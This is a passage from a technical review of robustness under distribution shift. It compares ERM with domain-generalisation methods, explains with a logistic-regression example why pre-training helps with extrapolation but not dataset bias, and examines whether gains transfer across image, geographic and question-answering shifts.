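ERM has the highest score on eight of the ten datasets. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, especially on Camelyon17, where the standard deviations are 6 to 8 points. But IRM scores too far below ERM on iWildCam and RxRx1 for the gap to be chance.

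CivilComments, a benchmark for detecting toxic online comments, is the clear exception. Models are scored by their accuracy on the demographic group for which they do worst. Every group appears in the training data, though some are rare, so group DRO can improve the score by giving a rare group more weight. The gains for CORAL and IRM come from an implementation detail that showed the model more examples from the minority group. Even group DRO's worst-group accuracy of 70.0% is well below ERM's average of 92.2% on the whole test set.

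Group labels can help when the training data already includes the group on which the model fails. Giving more weight to the training hospital where the model performs worst is much less likely to help at a hospital that supplied no data.

### Re-tests with pre-trained models

Recent work often starts from CLIP or another strong pre-trained model, and some of it reports larger gains. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports beating ERM by 4.1 and 4.7 points with two versions of CLIP. However, its method merges models, and model soups had already shown that averaging weights can help without domain labels. *What's in a Latent?* (2025) reports a DomainBed average of 66.3%, the highest in its comparison, for a method that adds features from an image generator and uses no domain labels. Both results come from the papers that proposed the methods.

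Reported leads can shrink when someone reruns the experiment. IB-ERM, which penalizes the amount of information the features carry, has a published score of 56.4% on Terra Incognita, 10.3 points above a published score for ERM. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran both with a ResNet-50 and got 50.3% for IB-ERM and 49.0% for ERM, a lead of 1.3 points. On OfficeHome, IB-ERM scored 1.5 points below ERM. The published scores may come from different experimental conditions, the problem DomainBed was meant to solve.

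Other comparisons also find limited gains. In *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026), the paper's own method was the only one that, on every pre-trained network, clearly outperformed training just the output layer. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) gave classifiers a description of each image's style, which improved most results on PACS but made little difference with the largest models. According to *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, forcing CLIP's features to be the same in every domain could even erase useful features that CLIP learned from many domains. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared objectives without pre-training and found none significantly better than ERM overall at recognising physical activities from phone sensors.

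Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, asked whether domain generalization methods were improving or just starting from better models. Before fine-tuning, they measured the similarity between CLIP's representations of each test image and its correct class name. After fine-tuning with a recent method, accuracy was almost zero on some of the images with the lowest similarity scores and nearly perfect on those with the highest.

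They then used this score to split five DomainBed datasets in two. On the well-matched images, some methods beat a model trained on the test domain itself. On the poorly matched images, every method did badly, and CLIPood, a recent method, did slightly worse than a combination of older ones. The poorly matched half probably also contains more wrong labels and unrecognisable objects, so the split may exaggerate the failure. Still, a higher benchmark score is weak evidence that a method has learned something general from its training domains, since most of that generality may come from CLIP's pre-training.

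### Extrapolation and dataset bias

Pre-training also helps much more with some shifts than with others. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) measured the effective robustness of 55 pre-trained models fine-tuned on ImageNet, against a baseline of 78 models trained from scratch. Some had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNetV2, the highest value was 1.8 points, even though the largest model had a billion parameters and had been pre-trained on two billion image-text pairs.

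They explain the difference by dividing failures into two kinds:

- **Poor extrapolation.** The shifted data contain inputs unlike any in the training data, such as night-time photographs for a model trained on daytime ones.
- **Dataset bias.** The training data contain a misleading pattern. If 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors, a model may learn to rely on the setting. It then fails when the pattern reverses, even though the training data included some outdoor cats and indoor dogs.

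Their rule of thumb is that pre-training can help with extrapolation but not with dataset bias. They derive it from logistic regression, a linear classifier that uses weights $w$ to label an input $x$ by the sign of $w^\top x$.

In an invented example, the label $y$ is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with equal numbers of each. Feature $x_1$ describes the animal's shape and matches the label in 80% of the training photographs. Feature $x_2$ describes the setting and matches the label in 90%. Within each class, shape and setting are independent. Feature $x_3$ describes eyeshine, which is visible only at night, and is zero in every training photograph because all of them were taken by day.

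1. Training minimises the loss
$$L(w)=\sum_i \ln\left(1+e^{-y_i w^\top x_i}\right)$$
2. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to
$$-\nabla L(w)=\sum_i \frac{y_i}{1+e^{y_i w^\top x_i}}\,x_i$$
This is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Since $x_3$ is always zero, $w_3$ never changes.
3. The loss has only one minimum in $w_1$ and $w_2$, and gradient descent with a suitable learning rate reaches it from any starting point. With enough data, the result is $w_1=\ln(0.8/0.2)\approx 1.39$ and $w_2=\ln(0.9/0.1)\approx 2.20$.
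4. The setting has the larger weight, so the model follows it whenever shape and setting disagree. ID accuracy is 90%. If the shift reverses the pattern, so that the setting matches the label in only 10% of photographs, accuracy falls to 10%. Pre-training that started the model with a large weight on shape and none on setting would make no difference, because training ends at the same two weights.
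5. Now suppose that at night only eyeshine is visible, with $x_3=1$ for cats and −1 for dogs. A model that starts with $w_3=3$ from pre-training gets every photograph right. One that starts with a negative random weight gets every photograph wrong. Both have the same ID accuracy.

In general, if $W$ is the space spanned by the training inputs, the final weights are

$$\hat w = w^{*} + \mathrm{proj}_{W^\perp}\,w_{\text{init}}$$

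where $w^{*}$ depends only on the training data, and the last term is the part of the initial weights perpendicular to $W$. That term has no effect on inputs inside $W$, so any benefit from pre-training is limited to inputs outside it.

The theorem covers linear models trained until the loss stops falling. Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning a deep network can also make it handle unfamiliar inputs worse. Stopping early can preserve some of the original model. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning CLIP gently on biased data preserved some effective robustness, but accuracy was generally lower both before and after the shift.

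The rule also doesn't apply to a zero-shot model, which was not trained on the biased dataset. For this reason, Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that mixing a zero-shot model with a fine-tuned one, as WiSE-FT does, can help with dataset bias. The limitation therefore applies to full fine-tuning on biased data, and pre-trained models used in other ways may not have it.

### Synthetic and natural tests

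To test the rule on real networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues made four altered versions of ImageNet. Two require no extrapolation:

- In one, half of the training images had a colour tint specific to their class, and the other half had a random tint. All test images had random tints.
- In the other, 500 classes supplied only 20% of the training images and the other 500 supplied 80%. The test set reversed these shares.

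The other two require extrapolation, because the test images were either tinted or upside down and the training images were neither.

The baseline was a vision transformer trained from scratch and measured at different points in training. The team compared it with two pre-trained transformers of the same size, one of them CLIP, using up to three fine-tuning methods for each. The pre-trained models had close to zero effective robustness on the two shifts that did not require extrapolation, but substantial effective robustness on the two that did. Training the output layer first, which had worked well against feature distortion, did not help with dataset bias.

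Natural shifts are harder to categorize. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from those in a shifted test set, and used its output to estimate how likely each image was under the two distributions. They counted an image as requiring extrapolation if it was more than five times as likely under the shifted distribution as under ImageNet's.

| Test set | Looks like ImageNet | Requires extrapolation |
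|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1,920 | 8,080 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 162 | 50,727 |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 |

On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, effective robustness was much higher on the images that require extrapolation. These images are also harder, which leaves more room for improvement, but the difference remained after the team reweighted them to match the other images' difficulty. The ImageNet-Sketch comparison is rough because only 162 of its images look like ImageNet images.

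Pre-training hardly helped on either part of ImageNetV2, even the 8,080 images that supposedly require extrapolation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be because ImageNetV2's images are harder, which would make difficulty a third cause of failure.

"Extrapolation" here also means going beyond the fine-tuning data, though the test data may still be well within what the model saw in pre-training. Pre-training on a domain that the fine-tuning data lacks helps a model with that domain, but it probably helps much less with a domain missing from both datasets, since the CLIP models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained only on photographs did poorly on renditions.

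### Fine-tuning on 64 images

If pre-training handles extrapolation, the fine-tuning data may not need to cover every kind of input. A small dataset could be enough, and it would be easier to clear of bias.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell whether a person is blond. 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a model can learn to use gender as a clue. Models trained from scratch had high overall accuracy but very low accuracy on their worst group. Fine-tuning CLIP on the full dataset gave very little effective robustness.

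The team then took 32 photographs of women and used an image-editing model to change each woman's hair from blond to another colour, or the reverse, leaving the rest of the photograph unchanged. In the resulting 64 images, age, gender and hairstyle gave no information about hair colour. CLIP fine-tuned on these images had high accuracy and high effective robustness, measured as worst-group accuracy compared with the baseline. Models trained from scratch on such data also had high effective robustness, but their accuracy was much lower, even with many more images.

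The fine-tuned CLIP also did better on men than models trained from scratch with the same accuracy on women, even though the training set contained no men. This fits the idea that pre-training enabled the model to extrapolate. Fine-tuning on 64 unedited photographs of women, half of them blond, also worked, but less well.

The experiment doesn't show how much the model learned from those 64 images. CLIP started as a zero-shot classifier with the class names "blond" and "non-blond", so it may already have been fairly robust. Choosing the training settings also required 32 separate datasets of this size, so the whole procedure used more than 64 images.

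### When both failures occur together

FMoW seems to combine the two failures. Its training images are from 2002 to 2012 and its test images are from 2016 and 2017, so a model has to extrapolate to later years. Models also tend to do worse on regions with few training images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore combined a pre-trained CLIP model with Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the output layer on data in which each region has equal weight.

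Pre-training and reweighting each gave some effective robustness in the worst region, and combining them gave the most. They corrected mostly different images, and the combination corrected most of the images that either method corrected alone. We would expect this if the two methods repair separate failures.

However, FMoW doesn't cleanly separate failures due to the change over time from failures due to regional imbalance. The output layer was retrained on WILDS validation data that were shifted relative to the training data, so reweighting may have helped with the later years as well as with the regional imbalance. Koh and colleagues also found that the gap between regions appears only when the test images come from later years, so it results partly from the change over time rather than purely from regional imbalance.

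In a more controlled, synthetic experiment, the team added a class-specific tint to 80% of CIFAR-10 training images and a random tint to the rest. Every test image had a random tint and an unfamiliar black border, so the model had to both extrapolate and ignore the misleading tint. As an ideal remedy for the bias, the team replaced the training tints with random ones.

Combining this remedy with pre-training gave the highest accuracy under shift, but not the highest effective robustness. The two remedies corrected more of the same images than they did on FMoW. The division still helps in choosing remedies, but their benefits don't simply add up when both failures can occur on the same image.

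Whether pre-training helps also depends on how strong the bias is. When 90% of the tinted ImageNet training images had their class's colour, instead of 50%, pre-training did provide some effective robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that randomly tinted images were so rare in training that the test nearly required extrapolation, and that a pre-trained model can learn more from a few such examples.

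*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that combined shifts usually lower accuracy more than single ones, but that when one shift is much harder than the others, its effect tends to dominate. A developer who removes a mild bias may therefore see little improvement if the model still can't handle a harder shift to a new domain.

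## Whether gains on one image shift carry over to another

Developers rarely have test data for the exact shift that will affect their model. They usually pick an intervention that worked on a public test set, such as ImageNet-R, and hope that it also helps with new cameras or new countries. Whether it does depends on the transfer of robustness, meaning how well an intervention's effective robustness on one shift predicts its effective robustness on another.

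### Measuring transfer

Let $\rho_s(f)$ be the effective robustness of model $f$ on shift $s$, the remainder after subtracting the accuracy predicted from its ID accuracy. The transfer between shifts $s$ and $t$ is the correlation of these remainders across models:

$$T(s,t)=\mathrm{corr}_f\big(\rho_s(f),\,\rho_t(f)\big)$$

To compare interventions instead of models, replace each remainder with the change that the intervention causes, $\rho_s(f')-\rho_s(f)$.

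An invented example shows why the subtraction matters. The predictions, rounded to whole percentage points, come from two lines with slope 1 on the logit scale and intercepts of −0.6 for shift A and −1.2 for shift B.

| Model | ID accuracy | A: predicted | A: actual | A: remainder | B: predicted | B: actual | B: remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% | 47% | +2 | 31% | 33% | +2 |
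| 2 | 70% | 56% | 54% | −2 | 41% | 43% | +2 |
| 3 | 80% | 69% | 71% | +2 | 55% | 53% | −2 |
| 4 | 90% | 83% | 81% | −2 | 73% | 71% | −2 |

The actual accuracies on A and B have a correlation of 0.98 because both rise with ID accuracy. The remainders have a correlation of exactly zero, so knowing that a model beats its prediction on A doesn't help us predict whether it will beat its prediction on B.

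The correlation ignores the size of the gains, so an intervention could add 10 points on one shift and half a point on another and still fit a perfect correlation. A few web-trained models far above both lines can also produce a high correlation even if the other models' remainders are unrelated. And if a model's measured ID accuracy is too high by chance, both predictions are too high and both remainders too low, which creates a spurious positive correlation. Using a separate half of the ID test images for each baseline would avoid this.

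Gains are most likely to carry over between test sets of the same kind. Transfer between different kinds of shift is less certain. DeepAugment and the drawings in CLIP's training data both helped with renditions but did little or nothing for effective robustness on ObjectNet. A gain on a mild version of a shift can also fail to carry over to a severe one. The most encouraging evidence comes from Wenzel and colleagues, who found that results on one shifted dataset help predict results on another from the same task, beyond what in-distribution accuracy predicts.

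### Nineteen methods on three kinds of shift

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, built shifts to order so that they could compare methods across them. They describe an image $x$ by a list of attributes $y^1,\dots,y^K$, such as an object's shape and colour. One attribute is the label and the others are nuisances. The joint distribution then splits into two factors:

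$$p(y^{1:K},x)=p(y^{1:K})\,p(x\mid y^{1:K})$$

They assume that a shift changes only how often each combination of attributes occurs, while the way attributes produce an image stays the same. In the test set, all combinations are equally common. If the task is to recognise shape and colour is the nuisance, the training set can differ from the test set in three ways:

- **Spurious correlation:** shape and colour go together in training, for example because most ellipses are blue.
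- **Low-data drift:** some colours are rare in training.
- **Unseen data shift:** some colours never occur in training, though at least two others do.

With one label and one nuisance attribute, these cases can be combined to describe any change in how often the attributes occur.

Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six datasets. Four contain simple objects under controlled conditions, and the other two are Camelyon17 and iWildCam. The methods include larger networks, augmentation, pre-training on ImageNet and domain-generalisation objectives such as IRM and DANN. They also include CycleGAN, an image-translation network that learns to change the nuisance attribute, for example by turning a red ellipse blue.

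| Shift | Best overall | Also helped |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | CycleGAN | Pre-training, standard ImageNet augmentation |
| Low-data drift | Pre-training | CycleGAN, standard augmentation, most domain-generalisation methods |
| Unseen data shift | Pre-training, standard augmentation | DANN, CycleGAN, other augmentations |

Results on individual datasets varied widely. Under unseen data shift, pre-training did best on the four controlled datasets but not on the two real ones. Augmentation or DANN did best on Camelyon17, and a vision transformer and a plain fully connected network did best on iWildCam.

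The effects of single augmentations varied just as much. Inverting an image's colours helped on two of the controlled datasets and hurt on the other two and on iWildCam. Random colour changes were essential on some of the controlled datasets but lowered accuracy on Camelyon17, even though colour is what differs between its hospitals' images. Gao and colleagues' stain augmentation, which imitates the differences in staining between hospitals, gave one of the largest gains on that dataset. How closely an augmentation resembles the shift evidently matters more than whether it changes colour.

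How methods compare can depend even on which attribute they predict. On dSprites, a dataset of simple drawn shapes, methods differed in how well they recognised shapes in an unseen colour. When Wiles and colleagues had them predict the colour of an unseen shape instead, every method was almost perfect.

They conclude that no method is always best and that nobody can choose the best one in advance from the dataset alone. However, they score each method by its change in accuracy relative to an ordinary ResNet, without correcting for ID accuracy. These scores show which methods help under each shift, but not how much of the benefit is effective robustness.

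### A study that reports consistent gains

Jeon and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They compared 26 algorithms in over 100,000 experiments and found that a method that improves accuracy under one shift tends to improve it under others, even if it was designed for only one. Simple augmentation did best overall.

A later study extended the framework of Wiles and colleagues to combinations of shifts. For instance, a training set might link shape to colour and also lack some backgrounds. The study uses 168 pairs of training and test data, of which five datasets supply 33 each. Of those 165 pairs, 99 use drawn shapes or images of toys, and 66 use real photographs of faces or clothes, selected by attribute to create the shift. Only the other three pairs, from iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17, contain shifts that arose from how the data were collected.

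Jeon and colleagues judged consistency by comparing each method's accuracy with a ResNet-18's under every type of shift. They didn't subtract the gain expected from in-distribution accuracy or correlate gains across shifts. These omissions matter because all four augmentation methods also raised accuracy in a control condition with no shift. A method that only made better use of the training images would produce the same pattern.

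The training sets were small enough to make that likely. In the control condition they ranged from 65 to 1,091 images, and augmentation is a standard remedy when images are scarce. Enlarging the training sets up to threefold on two of the datasets left the overall trend similar, but even the enlarged sets had at most 1,872 images.

### Results on the three natural shifts

On the five controlled datasets, augmentation raised average accuracy from 62.4% to 69.8% without pre-training, and from 81.5% to 83.7% with it. The results were different on the natural shifts. The fairest comparison there is probably with a plain ResNet-50, because on iWildCam the augmentation methods used the same amount of memory as a ResNet-50 and more than three times as much as a ResNet-18. The table compares the ResNet-50 with the average of the four augmentation methods.

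| Dataset | ResNet-50, from scratch | Augmentation, from scratch | ResNet-50, pre-trained | Augmentation, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 53.4% | 49.8% | 66.8% | 66.3% |
| FMoW | 28.6% | 29.7% | 49.8% | 49.2% |
| Camelyon17 | 75.9% | 74.2% | 86.8% | 89.4% |

Augmentation is ahead in only two of the six comparisons. Jeon and colleagues conclude that it also significantly improves robustness on real-world data, but this holds mainly in comparison with the weaker pre-trained ResNet-18.

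Jeon and colleagues don't report correlations between the natural shifts, but we can calculate them from the accuracies they report for 20 trained networks and methods. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that all 20 rank in the same order by accuracy on two datasets.

| Pair of datasets | From scratch | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam and FMoW | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| FMoW and Camelyon17 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
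| iWildCam and Camelyon17 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

With only 20 entries, a correlation below about 0.44 could easily arise by chance. Methods that do well on new cameras therefore tend to do well on later satellite images, but there is little sign that they do well at a new hospital. L2D, which learns its own augmentations, had the highest pre-trained accuracy on Camelyon17 (94.9%) but ranked 14th on iWildCam and 15th on FMoW.

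These correlations use raw accuracies, as in the invented example, so general differences in quality between networks probably inflate them. For example, IRM and the debiasing method UBNet were among the worst three or four on both iWildCam and FMoW. The correlations could be even lower with those general differences removed.

Jeon and colleagues also tested large vision-language models without training them on the tasks. Their accuracy averaged 82.3% on the controlled datasets and 32.2% on the natural ones. The larger of two CLIP models classified 13.7% of the iWildCam images correctly and did no better than guessing on Camelyon17. GPT-4o did best on iWildCam, at 51.8%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. The scores also depended on the wording of the question, which changed LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on drawn shapes by up to 37 points.

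Fine-tuning raised LLaVA-1.5 from 4.6% to 91.1% on iWildCam, a dataset of camera-trap photographs, so the model was able to learn the task. Its good results on faces and simple objects did not predict how poorly it would do on these photographs before fine-tuning.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies mostly answer different questions. Jeon and colleagues ask whether a method that helps under one shift also helps under another, and Wiles and colleagues ask whether the best method stays the best. For example, if one method adds 4 points on new colours and 1 point on new backgrounds, and another adds 2 and 3, both methods help under both shifts, but the best method changes.

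The two studies' aggregate results also agree in part. In both, the specialised domain-generalisation methods offered limited improvement. Wiles and colleagues found that pre-training, standard augmentation and CycleGAN each gave some benefit under all three kinds of shift.

Two studies disagree about how well hand-designed augmentation works with small training sets. Wiles and colleagues found that it did poorly when they reduced the amount of training data, but Jeon and colleagues got some of their best results from it with very few images. The studies use different datasets and settings, and neither tests which difference explains the conflicting results.

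Neither study measures whether effective robustness transfers between shifts. Methods that raise accuracy everywhere without adding effective robustness could produce the consistency that Jeon and colleagues report. Their result is useful to someone who needs a more accurate model, but it is weak evidence that robustness learned on one shift carries over to another.

### From mild to severe shift

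Transfer seems easiest when a shift changes in severity but not in kind. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of transfer on handwritten digits from MNIST. They added random pixel noise at ten levels, with standard deviations from 0.08 to 0.8 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. They trained networks on clean digits and digits with the mildest noise, using ordinary training (ERM) and more than 20 domain-generalisation algorithms, then tested them at every level.

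The networks that did best at the fourth noise level lost more than 10% of their accuracy at the fifth. They were often much less accurate under strong noise than networks they had outperformed under mild noise. The table gives accuracy at levels four, five and six, averaged over each algorithm's three best networks at level four.

| Algorithm | Small network | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.8%, 47.7%, 26.5% | 97.4%, 84.0%, 54.8% |
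| Spectral decoupling | 81.7%, 57.7%, 35.7% | 97.8%, 92.4%, 76.5% |
| Mixup between domains | 93.2%, 84.1%, 69.2% | 85.4%, 49.2%, 26.6% |
| CAD | 94.1%, 78.7%, 58.6% | 78.8%, 50.6%, 30.5% |

With a ResNet-50, ERM and spectral decoupling differ by at most half a point at level four but by 22 points at level six, so testing only at level four would not reveal the larger gap. However, ERM's results at level six also vary by about 15 points between networks.

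The ranking of algorithms is more stable than their accuracy. For the nine algorithms Li and colleagues list at these noise levels, the rank correlation between levels four and six, calculated from their figures, is 0.93 with the small network and 0.80 with the ResNet-50. High accuracy under mild noise therefore doesn't guarantee acceptable accuracy under slightly stronger noise, but an algorithm that outperforms the others under mild noise will probably still outperform most of them. Changing the network affects the ranking far more, since Mixup and CAD are the best of the nine with the small network and among the worst with the ResNet-50.

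Li and colleagues attribute the sudden losses to the features that networks rely on. Maps of which pixels influenced the answers suggest that an ERM network used small local details, while a CAD network used the overall shape of the digit. Local details work well until the noise hides them, and then accuracy collapses.

Robustness to a severe shift doesn't guarantee robustness to a milder one. Networks trained on clean and very noisy images of digits also did well on moderately noisy ones, but adding strongly rotated digits to the training data could lower accuracy on slightly rotated ones. On small photographs altered to look as if taken in the dark, training on moderately dark images helped at all milder levels, but training on the darkest ones hurt accuracy at milder levels and even on the original photographs.

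CLIP's robustness also depended on the kind of shift. Li and colleagues trained a new output layer on CLIP's features, using only clean digits, and compared it with a network trained from scratch. The two were about equally accurate on clean digits, but with a ResNet-50 the gap grew by more than 40 points at the first noise level, with CLIP doing worse. Under rotation, CLIP was only slightly worse at mild and moderate angles and much better at large ones. The team suspects that heavy pixel noise is rare in CLIP's training images, whereas rotated objects are common.

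All of these changes are synthetic, and several involve tiny images. *CNS-Bench* tests models on generated pictures of ImageNet classes, with shifts such as a gradual change to a cartoon style. The ranking of models by how much accuracy they lost changed with both the kind and the strength of the shift. VMamba, the state-space network, did better on these pictures than transformers and convolutional networks with comparable ImageNet accuracy. But as CLIMP's image encoder, it did worse than a transformer on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Its advantage on generated shifts may therefore not extend to real drawings, although the two comparisons also used different training.

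### Images from other parts of the world

Household objects look different from country to country, which creates a natural distribution shift. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 models on two datasets of such objects. DollarStreet has 38,000 images from 54 countries, and GeoDE has 61,000 images from six world regions. The models ranged from early ImageNet classifiers to CLIP models trained on two billion image-text pairs.

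The team fitted a straight line between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on each test set. The slope is the number of points gained on that test set for each additional point on ImageNet.

| Test set | Slope | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| DollarStreet | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| ImageNetV2 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| ObjectNet | 1.46 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.37 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.50 | 0.74 |

Richards and colleagues conclude that progress on the standard shifted test sets is about 2.5 times as fast as progress on geographic ones. Gains can still transfer when the slope is low, because the slope also depends on how hard the test set is and how well its classes match ImageNet's. Models that do better on ImageNet also do better on DollarStreet quite reliably ($R^2 = 0.93$).

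The $R^2$ values say more about effective robustness. If a fit has slope $m$ and the models' ImageNet accuracies have standard deviation $\sigma$, the typical distance from the line is

$$|m|\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-R^2}{R^2}}$$

Assuming that the same models went into every fit, the typical gap between a model's accuracy and what its ImageNet accuracy predicts is about six times as large on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions, as on DollarStreet. Many models therefore do much better or worse than predicted on ImageNet-R, but not on DollarStreet. Models that beat the prediction on ImageNet-R may still tend to beat it on DollarStreet, but their advantage can't have carried over in full.

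Average accuracy can hide failures in particular regions, so Richards and colleagues also measured the gap in accuracy between Europe, where models did best, and Africa, where they did worst. ResNets had an average gap of 14.5 points on DollarStreet and 5.0 on GeoDE, while the best CLIP model had gaps of 17.0 and 6.5. On DollarStreet, the gap more than tripled from the weakest model to the strongest because accuracy rose almost twice as fast in Europe as in Africa.

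Part of that growth may come from measuring in percentage points. Suppose the odds of a correct answer are always three times as high for European images as for African ones. When a model gets 5% right in Africa, it gets 13.6% right in Europe, a gap of 8.6 points. At 20% in Africa, it gets 42.9% in Europe, a gap of 22.9 points with the same odds ratio. This weakens the claim that progress itself made models less fair, though the larger gap can still harm users in Africa. On GeoDE, where accuracy was higher, progress on the standard test sets didn't predict any change in the gap.

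The usual robustness interventions made little difference to the regional gaps. The table compares versions of a ResNet-50.

| Training method | Average accuracy on standard shifts | GeoDE gap (points) | DollarStreet gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 30.3% | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 32.9% | 5.2 | 13.5 |
| AugMix | 32.5% | 3.1 | 14.2 |
| Texture debiasing | 31.1% | 4.7 | 16.2 |
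| Anti-aliasing | 30.1% | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| CutMix | 29.4% | 4.4 | 16.1 |

Only AugMix narrowed both gaps. The other four methods each narrowed one gap and widened the other, so the interventions that helped differed between the two test sets, even though both test the same kind of shift. Most of the changes are below two points and come from single pre-trained networks, so some of these differences may be noise. Larger models and larger training sets didn't reduce the gaps.

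Training on more representative data worked better. Richards and colleagues retrained only the output layer of a vision transformer on DollarStreet's training images, which raised accuracy on DollarStreet from 23.5% to 76.8% and reduced the regional gap from 17.1 points to 5.5. On GeoDE, which has different classes and supplied no training images, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 77.0% and the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6.

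The gain on GeoDE clearly shows transfer between two datasets with the same kind of shift, at least in raw accuracy. The very large gain on DollarStreet itself probably comes more from learning its labels, since the original model had to use ImageNet's class names. DINOv2, a network trained without labels on automatically selected images, had the smallest gap on GeoDE, at 2.5 points, but still had a large gap on DollarStreet.

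### Images collected for practical tasks

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested whether networks that do better on ImageNet also do better on practical tasks. They took 19 networks pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned each one on six such tasks. The table covers only networks with more than 70% ImageNet accuracy, and all scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

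| Task | Slope | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap images | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Melanoma | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.00 | 0.05 |

On four tasks the slope is 0.05 or less, so raising ImageNet accuracy from 70% to 83.4%, the best network's score, would add less than a point on each. The satellite task may have had no room for improvement, because most networks were already above 99%. The eye-disease task did have room, because more augmentation, larger images and additional data helped noticeably even though newer architectures didn't.

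These results don't directly measure robustness, because each network was trained on the task's own images and tested on images from the same source. The camera-trap test excluded new locations. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt distinguish such transfer learning from generalisation under shift, where higher ID accuracy often does bring higher accuracy on the shifted data. Their results show the risk of choosing a network for a specialised task by its ImageNet score alone.

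Pre-training a ResNet-50 with AugMix improved its accuracy on ImageNet but not on the two practical tasks it was tested on. RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen alterations, improved both.

One further analysis comes close to correlating remainders. For each task $t$, the team predicted a network's accuracy from its ImageNet accuracy and its average accuracy on the other five tasks:

$$\mathrm{acc}_t = a + b\,\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ImageNet}} + c\,\overline{\mathrm{acc}}_{\mathrm{other}}$$

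The second term significantly improved the prediction on every task except the satellite one, so ImageNet accuracy doesn't capture everything the tasks have in common. Networks that do better on some of these tasks than their ImageNet accuracy suggests therefore tend to do better on others too, even though the tasks range from leaves to microscope images. The shared advantage may be limited to a few families of networks, since the old VGG design did better than expected on several tasks, but 19 networks are too few to tell.

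## Evidence from language and tabular data

Researchers have repeated parts of the image work on text and on tabular data, such as census records. The results for text look much like those for images. In tabular data, accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data often don't follow the linear relationship seen with images, for a reason that seldom applies to photographs.

### Question answering on new kinds of text

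The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) tests reading comprehension. Each example has a Wikipedia passage, a question about it and an answer quoted from the passage. The usual score is F1, which here measures how many words a model's answer shares with a reference answer, from 0 to 100.

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, repeated SQuAD's collection procedure four times, using new passages from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon product reviews. They kept the instructions to workers almost unchanged, so little except the source of the text differed. They then tested over 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard. As a human baseline, they answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 others.

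| | SQuAD (ID) | New Wikipedia | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

The models lost 3.8 points on average on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. People lost 3.0 points on Amazon, but they had already lost 2.7 on the new Wikipedia passages, so the change of source accounts for only 0.3 points of their loss. It accounts for 6.5 points of XLNet-123's loss and 20.3 of AllenNLP BiDAF's. Harder or badly labelled questions therefore can't explain most of the models' drop.

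A straight line fits the models well, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 on the New York Times, 0.90 on Reddit and 0.89 on Amazon. On Amazon the slope is 1.36, so better models lose fewer points. XLNet and the human readers have the same SQuAD score, so the 10.4-point gap between them on Amazon is a difference in effective robustness. XLNet is unusually fragile, though. It lost nearly 10 points on the New York Times, far more than other models with similar SQuAD scores.

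Miller, Krauth and colleagues tested whether differences in the questions' answer types, sentence structure or required reasoning accounted for the drops. None of these explained more than a small part.

They also tested models trained on six question-answering datasets instead of one. The best of these, Delphi, beat every SQuAD-only model on Reddit and Amazon and was well above the line. Many of the others gained little or no robustness from the additional data, much like the extra-data models in the ImageNet testbed.

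### Zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned models

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compared over 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. SQuAD was again the in-distribution test set. The shifted test sets were 15 other datasets, drawn from sources including exam questions, film plots and medical articles. The baseline was the trend for models fine-tuned on all of SQuAD.

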